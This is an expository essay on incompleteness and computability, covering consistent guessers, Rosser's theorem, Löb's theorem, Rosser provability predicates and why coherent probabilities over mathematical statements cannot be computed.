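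We call anything that follows these rules for every M a *guesser*. We could build one from a program that solved the halting problem. We would ask that program whether M halts, then run M and copy its output if it does, or answer "no" if it doesn't. But a guesser doesn't have to reveal whether M halts, so the unsolvability of the halting problem does not immediately show that no program is a guesser.

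Suppose some program G is a guesser.

1. Write a program q that takes the text of any program p as its input.
2. q asks G to predict the output of p when p runs on its own text.
3. q outputs the opposite of G's prediction. Since G always answers, q always halts.
4. Now run q on its own text. If G predicts "yes" for this run, q outputs "no". If G predicts "no", q outputs "yes".

G is wrong about a run that halts, so it is not a guesser. In the halting argument, q sometimes had to loop forever. Here q always halts, so it does not help that G may give any answer about runs that never halt.

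For example, suppose G runs M for a million steps, copies the output if there is one by then, and otherwise guesses "no". When q runs on its own text, it has to simulate the first million steps of this same run before it can output anything. The simulation therefore finds no output, so G guesses "no" and q then outputs "yes".

Aaronson set the proof as a midterm question, and at least half of his students solved it. After he published the post, Makoto Kanazawa pointed out that Kleene's 1967 textbook contains essentially the same argument, and Aaronson now describes his version as a popularisation of Kleene's.

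### Rosser's theorem without Rosser's sentence

Aaronson was looking for a proof of Rosser's theorem that used only programs. He had worried that there might not be one, because Rosser's sentence depends on the order of proofs, and that order had no clear counterpart in a program.

Suppose T is consistent and proves or disproves every statement. Given a program M, we can search for a proof or a disproof in T of the statement "M outputs yes". We answer "yes" if we find a proof and "no" if we find a disproof. The search always ends because T contains one or the other.

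If M outputs "yes", we can write out its run as a proof of the statement in T. T is consistent, so it has no disproof of the statement, and our answer is "yes". If M outputs "no", we can write out that run too, so T refutes the statement and our answer is "no". If M runs forever, T may prove something false about it, but any answer is acceptable then. So the search would be a guesser, which is impossible. Therefore, if T is consistent, there is some statement it can neither prove nor disprove.

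The reduction from halting failed for theories that falsely prove some program halts. These mistakes don't matter here, because they concern only programs that run forever.

This proof also gives us a particular undecidable statement. Suppose only that T is consistent, and let q be the program that runs the search just described and reverses its answers. Let S be the statement that q outputs "yes" when it runs on its own text. q can produce an output only after it finds a proof or a disproof of S.

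- If it found a proof of S, it would output "no". T could verify this run and would refute S, so T would be inconsistent.
- If it found a disproof of S, it would output "yes". T could verify this run too and would prove S, so T would again be inconsistent.

So q searches forever, and S is undecidable in T. The order of proofs matters again here, because S holds exactly when q reaches a disproof of S before any proof. This makes the negation of S essentially a Rosser sentence. Amit Sahai, who had prompted Aaronson to write the post, gave a similar construction in the comments, with a program that halts or loops depending on which proof it finds first.

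### Inseparable sets of statements

Two sets with no members in common are *computably inseparable* if no program that always halts outputs "yes" on every member of one and "no" on every member of the other. The programs that output "yes" and the programs that output "no" are computably inseparable, because a program that separated them would be a guesser.

If T is consistent, its provable and refutable statements are also computably inseparable. Suppose a program always halts, outputs "yes" on every provable statement and outputs "no" on every refutable one. We could then guess the output of any M by running this program on the statement "M outputs yes". T proves this statement if M outputs "yes" and refutes it if M outputs "no", so we would have a guesser, which is impossible.

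This gives a second proof that no completion of T is computable. A completion contains everything T proves and nothing T refutes, so a program that computed one would separate the two sets.

Inseparability is a stronger result than this, because a separating program would not have to answer undecidable statements consistently. It could accept both a Rosser sentence and its negation, or accept "A and B" while rejecting A. It would only have to avoid rejecting provable statements and accepting refutable ones. Yet any program that avoids both mistakes must leave some undecidable statement unanswered. Otherwise we could run it alongside a search through T's proofs and get an acceptable answer to every statement, which is impossible. Either answer to an undecidable statement is acceptable, but the agent cannot always tell which statements are undecidable. Inseparability also rules out computable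 coherent probabilities over mathematical statements, and limits what an agent can learn from proofs that arrive in an unhelpful order.

A reader of Aaronson's *Incompleteness ex machina* (2018) asked why a computer couldn't add unproved conjectures as axioms, as he thought mathematicians do. Aaronson replied that the computer would have to choose between each conjecture and its negation, and that no algorithm can do this infallibly. Either choice is safe if the conjecture is undecidable, but if T refutes it, adding it produces a contradiction that may take arbitrarily long to appear. Aaronson also remarked that to change the world, an AI would only need to be as good as humans or better, not infallible.

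### Why guessing is easier than halting

An *oracle* is an imaginary device that gives a program the answers to an unsolvable problem. A program with a halting oracle can guess consistently. In the comments on his 2011 post, Aaronson asked whether, conversely, a program with a guesser could solve the halting problem. If not, he wrote, consistent guessing would be the first natural problem he had seen that was unsolvable but easier than the halting problem.

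We can't always find out whether M halts by asking a guesser about a program that runs M and then outputs "yes". If M halts, the guesser has to answer "yes". If M runs forever, so does the new program, and the guesser may answer either way. The method works if the guesser answers "no" about every endless run, but if it answers "yes" about some of them, a "yes" does not show whether M halts. A commenter called baz proposed a method of this kind and later withdrew it after realising that a guesser may answer differently about two endless programs that behave alike.

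Andrew Drucker, another commenter, answered Aaronson's question by showing that a guesser is not always enough to solve the halting problem. His first proof had a gap, but he then found that the result followed from known theorems. Taylor (2024), in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*, gives a different proof that no single method solves the halting problem with every guesser. The proof compares two questions about programs that use oracles.

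A halting oracle is not enough to decide, for every program that uses the oracle, whether that program halts. The proof that the ordinary halting problem is unsolvable also applies to programs with the oracle.

The other question is whether a program halts no matter which guesser it consults. A halting oracle is enough to answer it, because a finite search can confirm a "yes". To show this, Taylor describes the program's run with three kinds of variable: O_N means that the guesser answers "yes" about program N, R_s means that the run reaches state s, and H means that the run halts. The axioms specify how the run begins, how each state leads to the next (which may depend on O_N) and which states end the run. They also include O_N whenever N outputs "yes", and not-O_N whenever N outputs "no".

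A program can list all these axioms, because running N eventually produces its output if it has one. If N runs forever, neither the axioms nor the rules for a guesser determine O_N. So H follows from the axioms exactly when the program halts with every guesser. Any proof of H uses only finitely many axioms, and a search will find it.

Suppose a single method could solve the halting problem with any guesser. We could take a program that uses a halting oracle and replace the oracle with this method. The new program would halt with every guesser exactly when the original halts with the halting oracle. We could then use a halting oracle to decide whether the new program halts with every guesser, and therefore whether the original halts. This is impossible, because a halting oracle can't decide halting for all programs that use it.

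The proof depends on a program being able to list all the constraints on a guesser. A halting oracle also has to satisfy a constraint for each program that runs forever, and no program can list all of these constraints.

### Weak guessers and weak completions

Taylor's proof leaves open whether each guesser might solve the halting problem by some method of its own. The *low basis theorem*, which Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972, rules this out. The theorem is about infinite trees of yes-or-no choices where a program can check whether a given finite sequence of choices belongs to the tree.

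The guessers correspond to the infinite paths through such a tree. With the programs numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, a sequence of n guesses about the first n programs belongs to the tree if running each of them for n steps produces no output that contradicts a guess. An infinite path is then a sequence of guesses that no output ever contradicts.

According to the theorem, every infinite tree of this kind has a *low* path, meaning that a halting oracle can decide whether any program that consults the path halts. A commenter on Taylor's post explained that a low guesser cannot solve the halting problem. If it could, programs that consult it could do everything that programs with a halting oracle can do. A halting oracle could then decide which programs with a halting oracle halt, and we have seen that it cannot. The commenter also noted that reflective oracles, which let programs predict other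 programs that use the same oracle, can be low.

Drucker reports in comments on *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* that for every non-computable sequence of yes-or-no answers, there is a guesser from which the sequence cannot be computed.

An agent with a guesser can build a completion of T. It accepts or rejects the statements one by one, as in the earlier definition of a completion, but uses the guesser for the uncomputable step. For each new statement A, it writes a program that looks for contradictions in two theories, one that adds A to T and the accepted statements and one that adds ¬A instead. The program outputs "no" if it first finds a contradiction with A, and "yes" if it first finds one with ¬A. The agent asks the guesser about this program and accepts A if the answer is "yes" and ¬A if it is "no". If only one choice is consistent, the guesser's answer must select it. If both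 are, the program runs forever and either answer keeps the theory consistent.

Conversely, any completion gives us a guesser, because we can look up whether it contains "M outputs yes". *Guessing consistently and completing T are therefore equally hard.* Dana Scott proved a more general result in 1962, which *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016) states in terms of trees. Given any completion of Peano arithmetic, a program can compute an infinite path through any infinite tree of the kind described above.

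Deciding what Peano arithmetic proves is as hard as the halting problem, so it is harder than finding some consistent way to complete the theory.

Some completions are no easier to compute than the halting problem. In another paper, Jockusch and Soare (1972) showed that if a completion of Peano arithmetic is exactly as hard to compute as some computably enumerable set, it is as hard as the halting problem.

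### Why flipping coins does not help

Randomness can help when a problem has many acceptable solutions. No program can produce a non-computable sequence of 0s and 1s, but flipping a coin forever produces one with probability 1, because there are only countably many computable sequences (Bienvenu and Porter, 2014, *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*).

Randomness does not help when there is only one acceptable solution. De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro proved in 1956 that if a randomised program has a positive probability of producing a particular infinite sequence, some ordinary program produces that sequence too. Their theorem applies to the halting problem, but not directly to completions of T, because T has many.

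*Forbidden Information* (Levin, 2013) describes an artificial theory that, like Peano arithmetic, has no computable completion. But the theory comes with a computable list of pairs of axioms, and choosing one axiom at random from each pair gives a completion with probability 99%. Gödel's theorem alone therefore does not rule out an agent completing its theory by flipping coins.

Jockusch and Soare proved in 1972 that every randomised program has probability zero of producing a completion of Peano arithmetic. A completion gives us a guesser, so it is enough to show that every randomised program has probability zero of producing a guesser.

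Suppose a randomised program has a positive probability of guessing consistently about every M. By a standard theorem of measure theory, after some finite sequence of coin flips its chance of success is above 99%. An ordinary program can start from those flips and examine all possible further flips until it has found guesses about M with a total probability of at least 98%, then give the more probable answer. If M has an output, wrong guesses have a total probability of less than 1%, so this answer is right. The ordinary program would therefore be a guesser, which is impossible.

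This argument works because we can judge each guess separately. It does not apply to Levin's artificial theory, where the most probable answers to different questions may contradict each other.

Levin also shows how quickly the chance of success falls as the number of questions grows. He uses a universal probability distribution, which gives every possible set of answers at least as much probability as any randomised program does, up to a constant factor. He constructs a program P whose outputs contradict the most probable guesses about them.

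P goes through the 2ⁿ inputs of n bits in order. At each input, it takes the complete sets of answers that match its outputs so far and adds up the probability of those with "yes" at this input and, separately, of those with "no". When either total exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, P outputs the opposite answer, which eliminates more than 2⁻ⁿ of the probability. There is at most 1 to eliminate, so this can't happen at all 2ⁿ inputs, and P must run forever at one of them. Neither total exceeds 2⁻ⁿ at that input, so the sets of answers that remain consistent with P have a combined probability of at most 2 × 2⁻ⁿ.

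A randomised program's chance of guessing consistently on all n-bit inputs is therefore at most a constant times 2⁻ⁿ. Making the inputs ten bits longer reduces this bound about a thousandfold.

### Other physical sources of axioms

Gödel hoped that mathematicians would keep recognizing new axioms as evident, in a way no machine could imitate, and could eventually answer every clear yes-or-no question. This process need not be an algorithm or a series of coin flips, so the results about programs do not rule it out. Levin tries to rule it out with a theorem about information and a postulate about the physical world.

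The information that two strings share is, roughly, the number of bits we save by describing them together instead of separately. Levin had shown earlier that neither computation nor randomness can be expected to increase the information a string contains about a fixed target, apart from small error terms. One such target is Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a program halts if we choose its bits by flipping a coin. Levin's theorem implies that a guesser's answers to all n-bit questions contain nearly all the information in the first n binary digits of Ω. Any completion of Peano arithmetic therefore shares infinite information with Ω.

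This seems to conflict with the existence of low guessers, from which no program can compute Ω. Levin's explanation is that extracting the digits also requires knowing how briefly the guesser's answers can be described, which a program may be unable to work out from the answers.

The theorem does not limit what the physical world can contain, so Levin adds the *Independence Postulate*. Suppose an n-bit mathematical statement defines one sequence, and k bits of instructions are enough to locate another in the physical world. Under the postulate, the two share less than k + n + c bits of information, where c is a small constant. Ω has a short definition, so no sequence that we can locate with finite instructions could be a completion of Peano arithmetic. The postulate also implies that the sequence of all mathematical publications contains little information about the set of all arithmetical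 truths.

Levin calls the postulate unprovable and compares it to the principle that we cannot generate power from uniform heat. He supports it by observing that we seem able to explain complicated processes in terms of simpler ones, using deterministic and random models. Neither kind of model increases information about a target, so an unlimited supply of such information would need an elementary source with no further explanation. He grants that nobody can rule out such a source.

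Porter (2015), in *Mutual Information, the Independence Postulate, and Depth*, accepts the theorem but questions the postulate. He asks why Levin's definition of shared information is the right one, and notes that the postulate would rule out any physical process that solves the halting problem. Some researchers have argued that such processes are possible, and Porter thinks a conclusion strong enough to exclude them "ought not come for free".

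Porter is more concerned about sequences that computable procedures approach in the limit. Some completions of T are of this kind, and logicians call them *limit-computable*. A program can keep a provisional list of answers and, whenever it finds a contradiction, move to the first list, in a fixed order, in which it has not yet found one. Each answer changes only finitely many times, so the list settles on a completion. We could run this program on an ordinary computer, given unlimited time and memory. But we would have no general way to tell when an answer had become final, so it is unclear whether running the program would count as physically obtaining the completion.

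## What a theory can prove about its own proofs

A program can list some of the statements that are undecidable in T by searching the theorems of a stronger theory. An agent that reasons in T can use only T's own theorems, and if T is consistent, T never proves that any statement is undecidable in T.

### The derivability conditions

Write □A for Prov(⌜A⌝), the arithmetical statement that A has a proof in T. Most arguments about □ need only three *derivability conditions*:

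- D1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: T proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because T can check any particular proof. D2 holds because joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A and adding B as the last line gives a proof of B, and T can prove that this always works. D3 is D1 carried out inside T, so T must prove that if some number codes a proof of A, then some number codes a proof of □A.

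Martin Löb introduced these conditions in 1955, according to Kurahashi's *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019). David Hilbert and Paul Bernays had used a different set in 1939. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) points out that D3 can fail for Robinson arithmetic, so from here on we assume that T also has induction, at least for Sigma-1 statements.

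None of the conditions lets us infer A from □A. For example, the theory U consists of Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. U proves that 0 = 1 has a proof in U, but it does not prove 0 = 1.

### Gödel's second theorem

Let Con(T) be the statement ¬□(0 = 1), which expresses that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that if T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T). The proof repeats half of the first theorem's proof inside T. It uses the Gödel sentence G, for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G.

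1. T proves G → ¬□G, so by D1 and D2 it proves □G → □¬□G.
2. By D3, T proves □G → □□G.
3. Any statement and its negation together imply 0 = 1. So T proves □G → □(0 = 1).
4. Turning this around, T proves Con(T) → ¬□G, and therefore Con(T) → G.

T proves Con(T) → G, so if T proved Con(T), it would also prove G, which a consistent theory cannot do. T also proves G → Con(T), because if 0 = 1 had a proof, every statement would, including G, and G would then be false. So Con(T) and G are equivalent in T, as *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (Cheng, 2020) explains.

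Gödel only outlined this proof. The hard part is showing that T can prove the necessary facts about formulas and proofs. Saitou and Noguchi, who completed a Lean version in September 2024, found that the direct approach would have meant working with three nested formal systems. They avoided most of this by reasoning about models of arithmetic.

The theorem leaves open whether T refutes Con(T). U is consistent but refutes Con(U). If T is 1-consistent, it cannot refute Con(T), so Con(T) is undecidable in T.

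### Löb's theorem

An agent that trusts its theory T might want T to prove □A → A for every sentence A, meaning that if A has a proof in T, then A holds. If T is sound, all these statements are true. But Löb's theorem shows that T proves □A → A only if T proves A.

To prove the theorem, suppose T proves □A → A. By the diagonal lemma there is a statement L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → A). T then proves each of these lines:

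1. L → (□L → A), by the choice of L.
2. □(L → (□L → A)), from line 1 by D1.
3. □L → □(□L → A), from line 2 by D2.
4. □L → (□□L → □A), from line 3 by D2 again.
5. □L → □□L, by D3.
6. □L → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □L → A, from line 6 and the assumption that T proves □A → A.
8. L, from line 7 by the choice of L.
9. □L, from line 8 by D1.
10. A, from lines 7 and 9.

For example, T proves "if Goldbach's conjecture has a proof in T, then it is true" only if T proves the conjecture itself. Gödel's second theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where A is 0 = 1, because □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(T). Löb's theorem also makes it hard for an agent to approve a successor that reasons in the same theory.

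T can prove a version of the theorem about itself, □(□A → A) → □A. According to *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2025), Robert Solovay showed that if T is 1-consistent, this law and the derivability conditions yield every general principle about □ that T proves. A general principle here combines □ with "not", "and", "or" and "if", and holds for all statements. So no further law of this kind is available to help the agent.

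### No certificates of undecidability

Every statement follows from 0 = 1, so T proves 0 = 1 → A for any A. D1 and D2 turn this into □(0 = 1) → □A, which is equivalent to

¬□A → Con(T).

An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so if T proved that even one statement had no proof in T, it would prove its own consistency, which no consistent T can do. "A is undecidable in T" means that neither A nor ¬A has a proof in T. *A consistent T therefore never proves that a statement is undecidable in T.* If the agent ever derived such a result in T, it would have discovered that T is inconsistent. The result would also be false, because T would prove both A and ¬A.

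The agent has a similar problem with refutable statements. T proves that 0 = 1 has a disproof, so the agent can show that the label "refutable" is correct. But T does not prove that 0 = 1 has no proof, so the agent cannot rule out the label "provable".

A consistent T cannot even prove that some formula has no proof, without specifying which formula. Kurahashi (2025) notes in *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* that Gödel himself expressed consistency this way.

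T can still prove facts about smaller collections of proofs. For each number n, a consistent T proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* distinguishes this infinite family of statements from the single statement Con(T). For each finite set of its own axioms, Peano arithmetic can also prove that the set is consistent. An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that some statements are undecidable from its first thousand axioms, or its first million. Every proof uses only finitely many axioms, so these consistency results together cover all possible proofs of a contradiction, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove the general statement that every finite set of its axioms is consistent.

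### Adding consistency as an axiom

If the agent accepts Con(T) as a new axiom and reasons in T + Con(T), it can prove that T's Rosser sentence R is undecidable in T. Rosser's argument assumes only that T is consistent, and each of its steps can be carried out in T. T therefore proves "if Con(T), then R is undecidable in T", and the new axiom supplies the condition.

The same approach gives the agent only half of a proof that the Gödel sentence G is undecidable in T. T proves Con(T) → ¬□G, so the agent can show that G has no proof in T. It would also have to show that G has no disproof in T. Since G and Con(T) are equivalent in T, G has no disproof exactly when T + Con(T) is consistent. The agent would therefore have to prove the consistency of the theory it is now reasoning in, which Gödel's second theorem rules out if that theory is consistent. According to *On Gödel’s “Much Weaker” Assumption*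 (2022), Gödel mentioned the consistency of T + Con(T) as a condition for G to be undecidable.

T + Con(T) proves G, but an agent reasoning in that theory can't rule out that T refutes G. For example, U refutes Con(U), so an agent that added Con(U) to U would have an inconsistent theory, and its proof of G would be worthless. To prove that G is undecidable in T, the agent needs a stronger axiom, such as "T + Con(T) is consistent".

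Hamkins (2022), in *Nonlinearity and illfoundedness in the hierarchy of large cardinal consistency strength*, makes the same comparison in terms of the consistency assumption needed to prove each sentence undecidable. A statement A is undecidable in Peano arithmetic (PA) if PA + A and PA + ¬A are both consistent. For PA's Rosser sentence, PA proves that both extensions are consistent if PA is. For its Gödel sentence G, PA proves this only about PA + ¬G. The Rosser sentence of PA + Con(PA), which Hamkins calls η, is also undecidable in PA, but the consistency of PA does not provably imply the consistency of either PA + η or PA + ¬η. An agent that assumes only that PA is consistent can therefore prove that PA's Rosser sentence is undecidable, but not that G or η is.

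The agent can keep adding consistency axioms, but it can only prove undecidability for theories weaker than the one it is using. For example, T + Con(T) has its own Rosser sentence and cannot prove that this sentence is undecidable in T + Con(T). The agent could also treat consistency as probable instead of adopting it as an axiom, and logical induction makes this approach precise.

### Rosser's provability predicate

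Another possible response is to change the definition of "provable". Let □ᴿA be the statement that A has a proof with no disproof at least as early in the list:

∃y [Prf(y, ⌜A⌝) ∧ ∀z ≤ y ¬Prf(z, ⌜¬A⌝)].

This is *Rosser's provability predicate*. The Rosser sentence R is equivalent in T to ¬□ᴿR, just as G is equivalent to ¬□G.

If T is consistent, □ᴿ picks out exactly the same theorems as □. A statement with a proof has no disproof at all, so its proof satisfies the extra condition, and conversely, anything with a proof in Rosser's sense has a proof. Yet T proves ¬□ᴿ(0 = 1):

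1. T proves 0 ≠ 1. Let m be the code of a proof.
2. If T is consistent, none of the numbers 0, 1, …, m codes a proof of 0 = 1, and T can check this.
3. T therefore proves that any proof of 0 = 1 comes after m, and so has an earlier disproof.

So T proves that no contradiction is provable in Rosser's sense. Saitou and Noguchi report that Japanese logicians often call this *Kreisel's remark*, after Georg Kreisel. The same argument shows that T proves ¬□ᴿA for every statement A that T refutes.

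This does not conflict with Gödel's second theorem, whose proof needs all three derivability conditions. □ᴿ satisfies D1, so it must violate D2 or D3, as Kurahashi's 2019 paper points out. Löb's theorem also fails for □ᴿ. T refutes □ᴿ(0 = 1), so it proves □ᴿ(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, but a consistent T does not prove 0 = 1.

### Which conditions fail

D2 and D3 can fail for □ᴿ because T cannot prove that it is consistent. If T were inconsistent, every statement would have both a proof and a disproof, and □ᴿ would depend on which came first. A and A → B might each have a proof before any disproof, while B had a disproof before any proof. Then □ᴿA and □ᴿ(A → B) would hold but □ᴿB would not, so D2 would fail. D3 would fail if A had a proof first but □ᴿA had a disproof first. Neither can happen if T is consistent. *Universal Rosser Predicates* (2017) describes this in terms of models of PA. The standard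 and Rosser provability predicates agree in models where Con(PA) holds, and behave differently in non-standard models where it fails.

Kreisel asked whether □ᴿ satisfies D2 or D3 when we start from a standard way of listing proofs. David Guaspari and Solovay showed in 1979 that it satisfies neither for some lists. In *Derivability Conditions on Rosser's Provability Predicates* (1990), Arai constructed one list for which it satisfies D2 and another for which it satisfies D3.

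Arai's first list follows an ordinary list of theorems as long as the theorems are compatible under the rules for "not", "and" and "or". If a theorem clashes with the earlier ones, the program chooses an assignment of "true" and "false" that makes all the earlier theorems true. From then on, whenever the assignment makes a statement true, the program lists that statement before its negation. A statement then satisfies □ᴿ exactly when the assignment makes it true. D2 holds because if an assignment makes A and A → B true, it also makes B true. If the theory is consistent, no clash occurs and the list is the same as the ordinary one. Arai concludes that answering Kreisel's original question requires knowing details of the order in which a standard list produces its theorems.

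Weaker conditions than D2 and D3 can also prevent a predicate from being provably consistent. Kurahashi's 2025 paper considers predicates P for which a finite search can confirm that P holds of a statement, and proves that no such provability predicate has all four of these properties:

- It satisfies D3.
- It treats statements that are equivalent in T alike.
- If it holds of A and of B, then it holds of "A and B", and T proves this.
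- T proves that it does not hold of 0 = 1.

An agent that wants the last property has to give up one of the others, even though they all seem reasonable. Andrzej Mostowski's predicate, for example, counts every proof except those that end in 0 ≠ 0. T trivially proves that 0 ≠ 0 is unprovable in this sense. The predicate satisfies D3 and the condition on "and", as *Modal logics of conjunctively closed provability predicates* (2026) notes. But it does not treat equivalent statements alike, because it still counts proofs of 1 ≠ 1.

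Different ways of expressing consistency are also not always equivalent. For the ordinary □, "0 = 1 has no proof" and "no statement has both a proof and a disproof" are equivalent in T. Kogure and Kurahashi list a predicate that satisfies D3 and passes from any statement to its provable consequences. T proves that 0 = 1 is unprovable in this sense, but for some statement A, T cannot prove that A and ¬A are not both provable in this sense.

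### Whether Rosser provability is self-knowledge

An agent that proves ¬□ᴿ(0 = 1) learns only the result of checking the proofs up to m, so it learns very little about whether T is consistent. Suppose we add to Peano arithmetic an axiom that leads to a contradiction only through extremely long proofs. The new theory is inconsistent, but its short proof of 0 ≠ 1 still comes before any proof of 0 = 1, so 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense.

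To learn more, the agent would have to know that □ᴿ and □ agree. But if T proved □ᴿ(0 = 1) ↔ □(0 = 1), T would also prove Con(T). The agent can therefore infer ordinary consistency from Rosser's kind only if it already accepts that T is consistent.

□ᴿ also does not give the agent a general reason to trust its proofs. T proves □ᴿA → A for every statement A that it proves or refutes, but it does not prove □ᴿR → R. T proves ¬□ᴿR → R, so if it also proved □ᴿR → R, it would prove R, which a consistent T cannot do.

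Rosser sentences also depend on how we list the proofs. All Gödel sentences for the ordinary □ are equivalent in T, because each is equivalent to Con(T). Guaspari and Solovay showed that Rosser sentences are all equivalent for some provability predicates but not for others, as Aguilera (2021) explains in *Some Logical Thresholds*. In *Rosser sentences*, Solovay gave the definitions in Kleene's textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics* as an example for which it was unknown whether all Rosser sentences are equivalent.

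Hamkins asked whether a single formula ρ could avoid this dependence. For every statement φ, ρ(⌜φ⌝) would have to be undecidable in PA + φ whenever that theory is consistent, and if PA proved φ and ψ equivalent, it would also have to prove ρ(⌜φ⌝) and ρ(⌜ψ⌝) equivalent. Kurahashi and Visser (2026), in *Extensional Independence*, prove that no such formula exists. If one did, the diagonal lemma would give a φ₀ equivalent in PA to ρ(⌜φ₀⌝) and a φ₁ equivalent in PA to ¬ρ(⌜φ₁⌝). PA + φ₀ would prove ρ(⌜φ₀⌝), which is only allowed if PA + φ₀ is inconsistent. PA would therefore refute φ₀, and with it ρ(⌜φ₀⌝). By the same reasoning, PA would refute φ₁ and so prove ρ(⌜φ₁⌝). But PA proves any two statements it refutes equivalent, so it would also prove ρ(⌜φ₀⌝) and ρ(⌜φ₁⌝) equivalent, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

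The counterexample relies on inconsistent theories. Kurahashi and Visser also construct a formula that meets Hamkins's requirements whenever PA + φ is consistent. Dependence on presentation does not by itself disqualify □ᴿ, since ordinary consistency statements, as Hamkins points out, also depend on how we describe a theory's axioms.

Rosser's predicate gives the agent one advantage in the sorting task. For any statement that T refutes, the agent can now prove that the statement is not provable in Rosser's sense, which it could not do with □. But if T is consistent, the agent still cannot prove that any statement is undecidable, even in Rosser's sense. Suppose we treat ¬¬A as the same statement as A, as Arai does. If T were inconsistent, both A and ¬A would have proofs, and whichever had the earlier proof would be provable in Rosser's sense. T can prove this, so it also proves that if neither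 A nor ¬A is provable in Rosser's sense, then T is consistent. A consistent T cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that neither A nor ¬A is provable in Rosser's sense.

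## Probabilities that respect logic, and why they cannot be computed

No program can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may give either answer to the rest. An agent can't avoid this limit by giving each statement a probability instead, because no program can compute probabilities that agree with everything T proves.

### Coherence and logical omniscience

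Let P be a function that gives every statement in T's language a number from 0 to 1. P is *coherent* if it meets four conditions, which Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), adapts from the philosopher Brian Weatherson:

- P(A) = 1 if T proves A.
- P(A) = 0 if T refutes A.
- P(A) ≤ P(B) if T proves A → B.
- P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

These conditions imply other familiar laws. For example, T proves "A or ¬A" and refutes "A and ¬A", so the fourth condition gives P(A) + P(¬A) = 1. If T is inconsistent, no P is coherent, because every statement would need both probability 1 and probability 0.

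The simplest coherent P assigns 1 to every statement in some completion of T and 0 to all others. Weighted averages of such functions are also coherent. If one completion contains the Rosser sentence R and another contains ¬R, a weight of 1/2 on each makes P(R) = 1/2. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that every coherent P corresponds to a probability distribution over completions. P(A) is then the chance that a completion drawn from this distribution contains A.

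All completions agree about the statements that T proves or refutes, so a coherent P can be uncertain only about undecidable statements. Philosophers call this certainty about all consequences *logical omniscience*. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates it with the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, T can prove it by calculation, so T also proves "if 1 + 1 = 2, then this digit is a 7". A coherent agent must then be at least as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that has not calculated the digit might sensibly assign the claim a probability of 1/10, but a coherent P assigns it 0 or 1.

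People are not coherent in this sense. Marin Mersenne wrongly believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. Demski quotes Haim Gaifman's remark that this belief, together with Mersenne's other beliefs about multiplication and primes, implied that 0 = 1. No coherent P describes Mersenne's beliefs, although they were hardly unreasonable.

### Why no program can compute a coherent P

The proof uses only the first two conditions. Suppose T is consistent, and suppose that:

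1. P(A) = 1 for every statement A that T proves.
2. P(A) = 0 for every statement A that T refutes.
3. Some program takes any statement A, always halts, and outputs a number within 1/4 of P(A).

Given a statement A, we run the program and answer "yes" if its output is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. If T proves A, the output is at least 3/4, so we answer "yes". If T refutes A, the output is at most 1/4, so we answer "no". This procedure always halts and separates the provable statements from the refutable ones, which is impossible because the two sets are computably inseparable.

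The proof never adds probabilities together, so it also applies to functions that break the other laws, such as a program that gives a Rosser sentence and its negation 0.9 each. It also allows errors of up to 1/4, so the result does not depend on requiring exact values.

For any particular program we can write down a statement on which it goes wrong. Suppose the program outputs a fraction p(A) for each statement A. By the diagonal lemma there is a statement D for which

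T proves: D ↔ p(D) < 1/2.

T can prove what the program outputs on D. If the output is below 1/2, T proves D, so the program has given a theorem a probability below 1/2. Otherwise T refutes D, so the program has given a refutable statement a probability of at least 1/2. For example, an agent that searches for a proof or a disproof for a million steps and answers 1/2 if it finds neither will give D a probability of 1/2, although T refutes D.

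Every way around the result gives up one of its premises. If T proves or refutes every statement in its language, as arithmetic without multiplication does, a program can search for a proof or refutation and output 1 or 0. For theories with ordinary arithmetic, Demski's prior keeps the first two premises but gives up the third, since a program can only approach its values in the limit. If a prior is certain of every arithmetical truth, a program cannot approach its values even in the limit. Logical inductors assign computable probabilities every day, but the probabilities of theorems and refutable statements reach 1 and 0 only in the limit.

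Some proposals drop the demand that every theorem get probability 1. Gaifman's 2004 proposal, as Demski describes it, assigns probabilities only to a finite set of statements and requires an agent to respect only those deductions whose every step lies in the set. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* discusses a prior, named after Eisenstat, that generates statements at random. By a known time it has almost certainly produced either a given statement or its negation, so the prior can be approximated. By the proof above, any prior that a program can approximate to within 1/4 must give some theorem a probability below 1 or some refutable statement a probability above 0.

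### Demski's random theories

A program can approach some coherent priors in the limit. The one in Demski's paper comes from building a theory at random, one statement at a time. The statements come from a simple random grammar that picks each symbol with a fixed probability. It writes each variable's number digit by digit, with a 1/11 chance of each digit and a 1/11 chance of stopping. Every statement has a positive chance of coming up, and longer statements generally have a smaller one.

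Demski begins with no axioms except those of logic. To get a prior that is coherent relative to T, we begin with T's axioms instead:

1. Draw a statement from the grammar.
2. If it contradicts T together with the statements kept so far, discard it. Otherwise keep it.
3. Repeat forever.

P(A) is the probability that the process keeps A at some point.

This P is coherent. The process always discards a statement that T refutes, so that statement has probability 0. A statement that T proves can never contradict what the process has kept, and it has the same positive chance of coming up at every draw, so the process eventually draws and keeps it with probability 1. The same reasoning applies to B once the process has kept A, if T proves A → B. Nothing the process keeps after that can contradict B, so it eventually keeps B too, and P(A) ≤ P(B).

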